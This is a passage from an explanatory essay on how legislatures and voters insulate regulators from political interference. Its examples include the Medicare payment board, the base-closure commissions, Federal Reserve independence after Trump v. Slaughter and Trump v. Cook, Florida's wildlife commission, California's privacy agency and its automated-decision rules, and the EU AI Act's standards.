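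Seventy-one votes were more than enough to waive the three-fifths rule, so the Senate never had to decide whether a smaller majority could have ignored it. CBO had estimated that repeal would raise Medicare spending by $17.5 billion from 2022 to 2027. The estimate was uncertain, but it could not have been negative, since the board could only cut spending. Axios' *Congress keeps undoing its own efforts to control health care costs* (2018) pointed out that Congress had repeatedly voted, with bipartisan support, to weaken programmes of this kind. John McDonough, who helped draft the 2010 law, said the opponents of its cost controls were the groups those measures would have hit, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Several ACA cost-check measures repealed, delayed* (2018).

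### May a legislature bind the next one?

With the 2017 window, Congress tried to bind later Congresses, which the traditional rule against entrenchment forbids. In 1879 the Supreme Court applied the rule to an Ohio law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the county seat. The Court held that a later legislature could move the seat, because each legislature has the same power over public matters as the one before it.

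The law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport gave a more specific reason in 1995, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013). They argued that a statute that later legislatures cannot undo works like a clause of the Constitution, so Congress would be amending the Constitution without following the much harder procedure that Article V requires.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued that courts and scholars should drop the rule against entrenchment. They first showed that entrenchment is logically possible. Suppose a law bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds vote of each house to repeal the ban. A simple majority could repeal the two-thirds clause and then the ban, unless the clause also covers its own repeal.

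They then examined the reasons for the rule that one Congress cannot bind the next. The Constitution grants Congress legislative power without specifying how successive Congresses share it. Equality between legislatures does not require the rule either, since letting every Congress bind the next would also treat them all alike. Tradition is a weak ground because British and American legislatures have often tried to entrench laws. Relying on tradition also asks today's legislators to follow the practice of earlier ones in order to prove that earlier legislators cannot bind them. Finally, nobody objects to sunset clauses, which also control what happens under a later Congress by making a law expire on a set date.

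The comparison with sunset clauses is the weakest of these arguments. A later Congress can reenact an expired law by the usual procedure, but it cannot repeal an entrenched law that way. Posner and Vermeule reply that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, that a later Congress is entitled to get its way by passing a statute. They may be right, but voters who want to change a policy have to elect people who can change it, and entrenchment weakens the link between elections and policy in a way that expiry does not.

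McGinnis and Rappaport later proposed a middle position, which they called symmetric entrenchment, under which a legislature may require a supermajority for repeal only if the same supermajority passed the law. The payment board would have met that test in the Senate, which passed the health law with exactly 60 votes, but not in the House, where the vote was 219 to 212.

Posner and Vermeule's position gives the board only limited support. They hold that a statute which violates a valid entrenchment is illegal, but they leave open whether courts should enforce this, and the 2010 law expressly let each house change the procedures that protected the board. Formal entrenchment is also only one way to make a policy last. Levinson and Sachs (2015) count moving decisions to agencies as another, and they find the case for policing only the formal kind "uneasy".

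### Five rounds of base closures

Posner and Vermeule's best example of a useful commitment is the closing of military bases. Members of Congress could agree that the country had too many bases while each expected to fight to keep their local ones. A 1977 law had made closures so slow and easy to obstruct that the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

Congress authorised a commission to choose military bases to close in 1988, and further rounds followed in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. Under the 1990 act, which governed the last four rounds, the defence secretary drew up a list using published criteria. An independent commission held hearings and could change the list. In 2005, for example, it kept open a submarine base in Connecticut that the Pentagon wanted to close. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list, and could send it back once. After that, Congress had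 45 days to reject it by joint resolution. Members could not amend the resolution to save individual bases, and if it failed, the closures went ahead.

In every round, one house voted on such a resolution and defeated it by a wide margin. Support peaked in 2005, when 85 representatives voted to reject the list and 324 voted to keep it. The courts did not intervene either. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about the Philadelphia naval shipyard, the Supreme Court refused to review the president's decision to accept a list.

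| | Base closure commission | Medicare payment board |
|---|---|---|
| Power of Congress over a proposal | Reject the whole list | Substitute a plan with equal savings, or waive that condition with 60 senators |
| Result if Congress did nothing | The list took effect | The plan would have taken effect |
| Duration | Five separate rounds, each with an end | Every year, with one window for abolition |
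| Outcome | All five lists took effect | Congress repealed it unused |

### Why the closures survived

The base closure commission had the weaker legal protection. Congress could reject a list by simple majority if the president agreed, and it could repeal the whole procedure. Posner and Vermeule call this a "weak form of entrenchment" that only made changing course harder.

The base-closing procedure worked partly because members voted for it before they knew which bases would close, and because each list harmed only some of them. If a list closed 30 bases in 30 districts, the other 405 representatives lost nothing by accepting it, and they could expect their own bases to be at risk if the commission had to start again. The 30 could vote against the list and tell their constituents so. But every congressional district has doctors and Medicare patients, so the payment board could not spare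 most members in the same way.

The two boards also differed in how much Congress agreed on their goals. By the end of the Cold War, members of both parties accepted that some bases had to close, and they needed help only with choosing which ones. Congress never reached similar agreement on limiting Medicare spending. The health law passed without a single Republican vote, and by November 2017 the bill to repeal the Medicare board had 270 cosponsors in the House, 45 of them Democrats. A commitment device can help people who share a goal but distrust their own resolve. It does much less to constrain members who opposed the goal from the start or who took office later.

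Timing also mattered. The first base commission reported about two months after Congress passed the law, while the payment board waited for a forecast that never came. The board's opponents had eight years to organise, during which it had produced no savings and had no members to defend it. The restrictions on Congress may have hurt the board, because they gave critics a serious argument about democracy but could not stop a determined majority.

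The commission's success also had limits. The 2005 round cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $21 billion, and it saved less than the Pentagon had promised. During the 2010s the Pentagon asked several times for another round, and Congress refused. The authority for the 2005 round had expired, so the Pentagon needed a new law to hold another, which opponents could block without repealing anything.

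## The Federal Reserve and the independent commissions after June 2026

Defenders of insulated expert bodies usually point to central banks, which have the best-developed theory behind them and the longest record. The Medicare payment board never acted, but the Federal Reserve has operated since 1914. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only "for cause". Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, had similar protection until the Supreme Court ended it on 29 June in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Court kept the Fed's protection in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day. Both cases were about the president's power, and Congress can still change either body by statute, as it has done many times with the Fed.

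### Why a government might give up control of inflation

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government's best plan can stop being the best one after people have acted on it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government announces that it will never build dams on a flood plain, so that nobody builds houses there. If people build anyway, the government will want to protect them, and people who foresee this will build.

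Inflation works in a similar way. Workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. A government that has promised stable prices therefore gains from breaking the promise, especially before an election. But workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages from the start. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that the country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

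Suppose inflation of π percent does a country π² units of harm, and each percentage point of inflation above what people expected does it 8 units of good by raising employment. If people expect πᵉ percent, the net harm is π² − 8(π − πᵉ).

| | People expect 0 percent | People expect 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0 percent | 0 | 32 |
| Government delivers 4 percent | −16 (a gain) | 16 |

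The government's best choice is 4 percent, whatever people expect. People who understand this expect 4 percent, and the country ends up with a loss of 16. The loss could have been 0 if the government had been able to bind itself.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed, as a remedy, appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker in this example gives inflation four times the weight, he minimises 4π² − 8(π − πᵉ) and chooses 1 percent inflation. People expect 1 percent, and the country's loss falls from 16 to 1. Rogoff warned against appointing someone who cared only about inflation, because that banker would let unemployment rise too far after a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

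Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, objected that real central bankers do not try to surprise people into extra employment, so the theory solves a problem they don't have. Bennett McCallum's 1995 objection is more serious for anyone designing an agency. Discussing a related proposal to penalise central bankers for inflation by contract, he pointed out that the government must enforce the contract and has the same reason as before to let inflation rise. Rogoff's banker has the same weakness if the government can dismiss him or change his instructions once workers have signed their wage contracts. Delegation therefore helps only to the extent that taking the power back is slow or difficult.

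### The evidence on central banks

The best-known early test, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and roughly 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent ones. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment.

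A comparison of sixteen countries cannot establish causation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s might have kept prices stable under any central bank law. Adam Posen argued that strong opposition to inflation from banks and other financial firms produces both an independent central bank and low inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they allowed for other factors.

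Later work mostly finds that central bank independence lowers inflation, though the effect is less clear-cut. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reviewed 59 studies in 2010 and found that journals had favoured significant results, but that some effect on inflation remained after they corrected for this. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found that more independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013, and that the link was stronger in democracies. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reported in 2008 that reforms worked best in countries with moderate constraints on politicians. Where constraints were very weak, politicians ignored the new law, and where they were already strong, the law added little.

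Legal protection also does not stop pressure. Carola Binder (2021) found reports of political pressure on about a tenth of central banks in an average year since 2010, nearly always for lower interest rates. Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easy money before the 1972 election, although he could not dismiss a governor without cause. Using records of meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials, Thomas Drechsel (2024) estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the US price level by more than 8 percent and does little for output. The estimate depends heavily on the Nixon episode, but it is the most direct American evidence that interference harms the economy.

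The case for independence is also easier to make for central banks than for most safety regulators, for two reasons. Nearly everyone agrees that inflation should be low, and the government publishes the figure every month, so the public can see whether the experts are keeping it low. A nuclear regulator succeeds when accidents do not happen, so voters cannot easily tell a good regulator from an overcautious one.

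### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC has five members with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, not executive. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities, and Slaughter sued.

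She lost six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out an act of Congress against private parties. The FTC does so by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

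The ruling covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar removal protections, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) calls their legal footing precarious. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent names the regulators of nuclear power, energy markets and dangerous consumer products. The next day the Court declined to hear an appeal by a dismissed member of the board that protects civil servants, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The FTC now has only Republican members, and a president can dismiss commissioners of the other party and leave their seats empty, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains. The Court did not decide whether the agencies' past actions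 remain valid, and the law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to challenge some of them.

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that Congress had built these agencies for 90 years on the Court's assurance that they could be independent. In her view, Congress gave them wide powers and used mixed membership and fixed terms to keep one party from controlling those powers. The agencies now keep the powers without that protection.

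Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, doubted that Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known that presidents would control the result. He also shared Bull's concern that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back. His remedy is for the Court to limit delegation, which would leave expert agencies with less to decide under any president.

### *Trump v. Cook*

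In August 2025 the president tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation that before joining the board she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111 years. A district judge ordered that she stay in office while she challenged the dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

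The Court refused by five votes to four. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by the three *Slaughter* dissenters and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, so only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in both majorities. They held that courts may review whether a president has cause, that the standard for cause is substantial, and that a governor must receive notice of the evidence and a chance to reply before removal, whereas Cook had received only a social media post. The Court chose not to define "cause" fully, and the ruling does not settle whether the president may dismiss her after a proper procedure.

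The government had not claimed that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional, but the majority upheld it anyway, in response to a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas. It relied mainly on history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816, and private stockholders chose most or all of their directors. The opinion also cites the Revolutionary War, when Congress had printed so much money that it decided "to tie its own hands" by letting a bank issue the currency. This is the time-inconsistency argument that Kydland and Prescott made two centuries later. The majority also relied on the Fed's design, including its control of its own budget and its use of privately owned regional banks, whose representatives help set interest rates. Kavanaugh added that even brief doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the world economy.

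Thomas replied that the early banks had no governmental power and did not regulate anyone, whereas the Fed can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, thought the Court should have ruled only on the points the lower courts had decided, and would have granted the government's request on those. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that nobody had argued the constitutional question. She also asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception.

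Her question is hard to answer. The historical argument fits interest-rate setting fairly well but bank supervision poorly, and under *Slaughter* writing rules for banks and fining them would count as executive power. The majority upheld the Fed's existing enforcement powers without explaining how each relates to monetary policy. In a footnote, it warned that Congress might not be able to add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Sotomayor asked in *Slaughter* why other bodies should not be protected for the same reason, since political interference can do harm there too.

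### Congress and the president

A ban on dismissal protects officials from the president but not from Congress. Roberts went further in *Slaughter*, arguing that commissioners who lack the president's protection become more obedient to Congress. He quoted Kagan, who had written as a law professor in 2001 that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it. The accounting board's retreats in 1994 and 2009 fit that pattern, though its members were private citizens. Members of the Medicare payment board would have had protection from dismissal much like that of FTC commissioners, but Congress abolished the board anyway.

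The early national banks had the same weakness. Stockholders kept both banks independent from day to day, but Congress let the first bank's charter expire in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the second's in 1832. The Fed's charter has no end date, but its other terms are ordinary law. Congress removed the governors' removal protection in 1933, apparently by accident, and restored it two years later. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court wrote, "Any change in that scheme must come from Congress, not the courts." The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) observes that Congress could make governors removable at will or list the permitted causes for removal.

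Congress has also changed the Fed's goals. A 1977 amendment instructed it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Congress could amend that instruction to cover only prices, or to put employment first, and the governors would have to follow it even if they could not be removed from office.

Emergency lending is the second example. A Depression-era provision let the Fed lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and in 2008 the Fed used it to rescue the insurer AIG with an initial $85 billion. The bailout was very unpopular, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act confined such lending to programmes open to many borrowers and required the approval of the treasury secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Here Congress itself reduced the Fed's independence from the president. Critics fear the change will slow the response to the next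 panic, while supporters think elected officials should answer for risking that much public money.

The main protection for interest-rate decisions against Congress has been the difficulty of passing a bill. In January 2016, a 53 to 44 Senate vote to take up a proposal for congressional audits of monetary policy fell short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Members also know that investors would react badly to a law that set interest rates. The filibuster would protect a new regulator too, but few investors would sell government bonds because Congress had overruled, for example, a chemical safety board.

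### Courts after *Loper Bright*

Courts also defer less to agencies than they once did. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring companies objected to paying for government monitors on their boats. The fisheries agency thought its statute allowed the charge, though the text did not mention it. The Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, particularly if it rests on facts the agency knows well.

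The decision left in place judicial deference to agencies on facts and policy. A court reviewing a technical finding asks whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its conclusion, not whether the judge agrees with it. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The 2010 wolf litigation raised both a question about what the statute means, whether an agency may protect part of a population, and a question of fact, whether wolves from different areas interbreed.

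Suppose a statute lets an agency block the release of AI models that pose a "severe risk to public safety". A judge would decide whether those words cover damage to the banking system. The judge would uphold the agency's finding that a particular model can break into bank software if the agency's tests reasonably supported it. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can also let the agency define "severe risk" by rule. Judges then check that the definition stays within the statute's limits and is soundly reasoned.

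Judges have used the same principle against the president. In *Cook*, the government argued that only he could decide what counts as cause. The majority cited *Loper Bright* and replied that courts interpret the limits of any discretion Congress grants.

Clear drafting also matters because, since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for regulatory powers of great economic or political significance. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover a new technology will therefore often lose, even if its science is good.

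### What Congress could give a new safety agency

The table applies these rulings to a new federal agency with power to bind companies, for AI or anything else.

| Feature | Could Congress grant it? |
|---|---|
| Commissioners whom the president can dismiss only for cause | Almost certainly not |
| Fixed terms and seats for both parties | Yes, but the president can dismiss the members |
| Minimum attendance or supermajority votes | Yes, though dismissals could then stop the agency from acting |
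| Funding from a levy on industry | Yes, until Congress changes it |
| Power to define technical terms in the statute | Yes, if the statute clearly grants it |
| Deference in court on technical findings | Yes, under the existing rules |
| Protection from a later statute | No |

The Congressional Research Service lists the voting rules among the options still open to Congress. If a five-member commission needs four votes to act and the president dismisses two members, the remaining three can neither repeal a safety rule nor issue one. That would suit an agency whose main rules are already in place, but not one that has to respond within days to a dangerous product.

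Separate funding is worth having, but Congress can easily reduce it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from annual spending bills, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024 by seven votes to two. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, in a budget bill that opponents could not filibuster.

Housing a new regulator inside the Fed to gain its protection would probably fail because of the footnote in *Cook*. Splitting the work between two bodies is more promising. The Supreme Court stated in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and it distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. Congress could therefore set up an independent body to test products, investigate accidents and publish its findings, and leave binding decisions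 to an agency under the president. The president could ignore the findings but could not easily suppress them. The boundary is uncertain, though. Sotomayor's list of bodies that may lose their protection includes the Chemical Safety Board, whose main job is to investigate accidents.

The status of an agency's scientists is less settled than that of its leaders. Civil service law generally protects career staff from being fired without good reason, and *Slaughter* did not address them. But Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language is exceptionally broad. Gorsuch noted that the administration has already moved tens of thousands more posts into a category without the usual protection. Even if the president can fire an agency's head at will, the agency can still produce a finding he dislikes if the staff who did the work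 can keep their jobs.

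## Regulators protected by a constitution or a popular vote

Congress cannot protect a federal agency from its own later statutes, but the voters of a state can protect a state agency from their legislature. They can write the agency into the state constitution, which outranks any state statute, as Florida's voters did for a wildlife commission. Florida's courts have struck down statutes that conflicted with the commission's rules. In some states, voters can also pass a law by initiative and limit how the legislature may amend it, as California's voters did in 2020 for a privacy agency. That agency still has all the powers the voters gave it, but in 2025 it narrowed its rules on automated decisions after legislators and the governor wrote to complain.

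### Florida's wildlife commission

Florida's constitution (Article IV, section 9, *Fish and wildlife conservation commission*, reproduced by FindLaw) gives the commission the state's regulatory and executive powers over wild animals and freshwater life. The governor appoints its seven members, with the state senate's approval, to staggered five-year terms. The legislature may pass laws "in aid of the commission, not inconsistent with this section", sets licence fees and penalties, and controls how the commission budgets, hires and buys. It can therefore make the commission's work harder, but it cannot set a hunting season. The section does not require any member to know about wildlife, so its protection does not depend on the members' expertise.

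Florida voters created the commission's predecessor, which regulated game and freshwater fish, in 1942. Three years later the legislature tried to get around it by passing acts that declared Lake Okeechobee, a freshwater lake, and part of the St. Johns River to be salt water. Joe Griffin, arrested for breaking a commission fishing rule, said he had relied on those acts. In *State Ex Rel. Griffin v. Sullivan* (1947), the Florida Supreme Court held that the acts were invalid and that Griffin's good faith was irrelevant. The legislature had no power to change a reasonable commission rule on how people may catch freshwater fish.

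The Florida Supreme Court's *Whitehead v. Rogers* (1969) applied the same principle to an older law. The commission had opened a dove season that ended on Sunday 3 November 1968, and a sheriff arrested Willie Rogers that day under an 1859 ban on using firearms on Sundays. The court agreed that gunfire disturbs a quiet Sunday, but held that the people had given the commission the power to fix hunting seasons, Sundays included. Statutes that aid the commission remain valid. In *Bronson v. State* (1955), a man caught with ten undersized alligators argued that the 1942 amendment had abolished the law under which the officer acted, but the court disagreed because that law aided the commission.

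### Manatees and sea turtles

Until 1998 the legislature had sole power over marine life. A citizens' petition proposed to give the commission that power too, but in January 1998 the Florida Supreme Court took it off the ballot because its summary did not tell voters how much power the legislature would lose. A separate commission that periodically proposes constitutional changes then drafted a narrower version, which voters approved that November. The amendment merged the wildlife commission with the Marine Fisheries Commission, which the legislature had created by statute.

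In 1999 the legislature ordered the merged commission to follow the state's general law on administrative procedure when making rules for marine species that were endangered, threatened or "of special concern". That law gives procedural rights to anyone whose substantial interests a rule affects. The Save the Manatee Club and others sued, arguing that the constitution now gave the commission power over all marine life and that the legislature could not restrict how it used that power. The commission sided with the legislature.

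In *Caribbean Conservation Corp., Inc. v. Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission* (2003), the Florida Supreme Court also mostly agreed with the legislature. It noted that the commission has "the" regulatory powers of the state over land animals and freshwater life, but only "regulatory and executive powers" over marine life. Another clause transferred the powers that the Marine Fisheries Commission had held on 1 March 1998, when a different department was responsible for endangered and threatened marine species. The drafters intended to leave those species with that department, and one told his colleagues that they "did not move, for instance, manatees or turtles". The court struck down the requirement only for species "of special concern", because no statute had given that group to the other department.

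The legislature therefore cannot change the catch limit for freshwater bass, but it can rewrite the state's manatee rules by ordinary statute. The protection covers only the powers the drafters agreed to transfer, which did not include authority over the species most at risk.

Voters can also add to the constitution. The Florida Constitution's section *Fishing, hunting, and the taking of fish and wildlife* now makes hunting and fishing a public right and the "preferred means" of managing wildlife, but it leaves the commission's authority intact.

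### Proposition 24 and its one-way clause

In 2018 more than 629,000 Californians signed petitions for a privacy initiative, and the legislature passed a privacy law in response. The next year legislators considered many amendments, some of which would have weakened it. Supporters of the law, led by the property developer Alastair Mactaggart, put a second initiative on the ballot, and voters adopted it as *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), known as Proposition 24.

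Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which has a five-member board, and guaranteed it $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative houses appoint one each. Members may not take instructions from anyone, yet they serve "at the pleasure of their appointing authority", so the official who chose them can dismiss them at any time.

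The legislature may amend the act by a simple majority, with the governor's signature, but only in ways that are consistent with and further its purpose of strengthening consumers' privacy protections. An amendment may make the law work better for business as long as it does not weaken privacy. In 2024, for example, the California Legislature's *SB 1223* added data about a person's brain and nerve activity to the information that gets extra protection. A bill to remove such data would almost certainly fail this test.

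This limit has a constitutional basis, unlike the Medicare board's clause, which one Congress tried to impose on later Congresses. According to a passage quoted by Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind the proposition, the legislature needs another popular vote to amend or repeal an initiative unless the initiative allows otherwise. Voters can therefore allow the legislature to make no amendments, any amendments, or only those that meet a condition.

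The legislature first judges whether an amendment qualifies, and it usually declares in the bill that it does. A court reviews that judgment only if somebody sues, and the agency has no veto. The leading case concerns Proposition 103, a 1988 initiative that cut insurance premiums and tightened control of rates. The legislature later exempted companies that sell surety bonds, which guarantee, for example, that a builder will finish a job. In *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption because excluding one kind of insurance did not further a broad reform. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the unanimous ruling opened the way to about $100 million in refunds.

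Ten years later, in *Foundation for Taxpayer etc. Rights v. Garamendi*, an appeals court applied the same clause to a law on drivers without previous insurance, which Mercury Insurance had sought. According to Consumer Watchdog, a group that campaigned for Proposition 103, the initiative forbids insurers to charge drivers more for lacking previous insurance, and the court struck the law down.

The test still favours the legislature in doubtful cases. Judges presume that an amendment is valid and uphold it if "by any reasonable construction" it furthers the initiative. In 2016 voters passed Proposition 57, which left judges to decide whether to try a juvenile as an adult. The legislature then barred such trials for 14- and 15-year-olds, and the California Supreme Court upheld the change in *O.G. v. Superior Court* (2021). The California District Attorneys Association (2020) had warned the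 court that upholding it would reduce the limit on amendments to "a pretense".

These cases suggest that the legislature can extend an initiative, and can adjust it where its purposes conflict, but cannot exempt an industry from it. A bill exempting advertisers from the privacy law would closely resemble the surety exemption. But the clause restrains only statutes, so the agency can narrow its own rules at any time if it follows the usual procedure and stays within the act.

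### The automated decision-making rules

Proposition 24 instructed the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to write rules letting people find out how businesses use automated decision-making about them, and opt out. The rules were due by July 2022, but the agency was still drafting them two years later. The CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (July 2024) covered any technology that used personal data to make a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. A business that relied mainly on a computer's score would have been covered even if a manager made the final choice. On 8 November the board voted to begin formal rulemaking.

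Mactaggart, by then a board member, thought the draft went beyond the agency's authority, according to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which opposed the rules. On 19 February 2025, 18 of the state's 120 legislators, from both parties, made the same argument in the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). They wrote that Proposition 24 did not mention AI and that the legislature had never authorised the agency to regulate it. They also asked the board to redraft the whole package, which included cybersecurity audits, citing estimates that it would cost $3.5 billion in its first year and initially eliminate 98,000 jobs. The letter was on the legislature's letterhead, but Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) reported that its lead signer, Jacqui Irwin, confirmed CalChamber had drafted it.

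The board began to weaken the draft in March, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that joined unions and others in urging the board to carry on with the rules. On 23 April Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board that it could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate" (quoted in KQED, *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*). About a week later the board voted unanimously for a much narrower version. It adopted the final text 5–0 on 24 July, and the rules took effect in January 2026, though businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

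The agency listed its changes in the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The table shows the main ones.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Rules as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the technology | Makes, replaces or substantially facilitates a decision | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services | Lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and health care |
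| Behavioural advertising | Covered | Not covered |
| AI | Defined, with duties for some uses | Not mentioned |
| Risk assessments | Businesses send the agency shortened versions | Businesses report how many they did and supply full reports on request |

The first change matters most. A technology now counts only if a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, consider this a fairly high bar and note that the older wording might have covered calculators and spreadsheets. Critics expect employers to escape the rules by calling their software advisory. Agency staff estimated that the changes cut first-year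 costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempted 90 percent of the businesses originally covered, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*.

### What the letters achieved

The legislature would have struggled to make these changes by statute. A bill exempting insurance decisions or behavioural advertising from the rules would have had to further consumer privacy, and opponents could have cited the surety case against it. A letter does not have to meet that test, and nobody can challenge one in court. Within three months, the board delivered both changes requested in the letters, narrower rules and no regulation of AI.

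The letters were less decisive than their timing suggests, however. Mactaggart had objected to the draft three months before the legislators wrote, and he had sponsored the initiative whose meaning was in dispute. He also feared that industry lawsuits would swamp the agency's small staff, KQED reported. Two leading supporters of the stricter rules, the board member Vinhcent Le and the executive director Ashkan Soltani, had left in the months before the vote. When the board adopted the rules, the chamber of commerce complained that the requests from the governor and legislators had fallen "on deaf ears" (CalChamber, 2025).

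The agency never conceded that the draft exceeded its powers. It said instead that it made the changes to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time" and to match other jurisdictions, and it may widen the definitions again later. The act allows this policy choice about costs, since voters asked the agency to consider the effect on business. If the draft did go beyond Proposition 24, narrowing it also brought the agency back to what voters had approved, but no court ruled on whether the draft went too far.

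Pressure probably explains part of the retreat, and the board's design made that pressure more effective. The governor and the legislature's leaders appoint four of its five members and can dismiss them, so those members had reason to take Newsom's letter seriously. Florida's commissioners, by contrast, have fixed terms. The accounting board gave way similarly in 2009, after a hearing and without a statute, but Congress could have carried out its threat, while California's legislature probably could not have.

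### Costs of the protection

Mistakes are harder to correct when a constitution or a popular vote protects the rule. Congress could suspend the Delaney clause for saccharin because the clause was an ordinary statute. If voters had passed it as an initiative that, like Proposition 24, let the legislature make only amendments that further its purpose, an exemption for a substance that caused cancer in rats would hardly have qualified, and the legislature would have had to hold a statewide vote. Florida's legislature cannot correct a bad hunting rule itself. It must wait for the commission to change the rule, for a court to find it unreasonable, or for voters to amend the constitution.

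Initiatives also favour people who can pay for campaigns. Mactaggart's campaign supported privacy, but on the same ballot in 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million to pass Proposition 22, which lets them treat their drivers as contractors and requires a seven-eighths vote in each house for any amendment. Companies facing an initiative on AI safety could write a milder rival measure. The rival might win through a clause like the one in Proposition 24, which provided that if another privacy measure appeared on the ballot, the one with more votes would cancel the other entirely.

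Neither method protects a rule from Congress, because federal law prevails over state constitutions as well as state statutes. Florida's commission cannot open a season on an animal that federal law protects, and Proposition 24 expressly gives way where federal law conflicts with it. The privacy board was already considering this risk in 2025, when KQED reported that technology lobbyists might ask Congress to replace California's protections with weaker federal rules.

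## Technical standards under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union has split the job of writing its AI rules among its legislators, private standards bodies and the European Commission, whereas California gave its rules on automated decisions to one agency. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The Act states in general terms what companies must achieve, and the standards bodies were supposed to work out how. The standards bodies were late, and in July 2026 the legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months.

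### Requirements in the Act, methods in the standards

The Act bans a few uses of AI and treats a longer list as high-risk. Some high-risk systems do sensitive work listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or helping the police. Others are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts and medical devices.

Articles 9 to 15 require the maker of a high-risk system to manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records and let people oversee it. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and any remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act does not specify, for example, how many qualified candidates a hiring program may wrongly reject.

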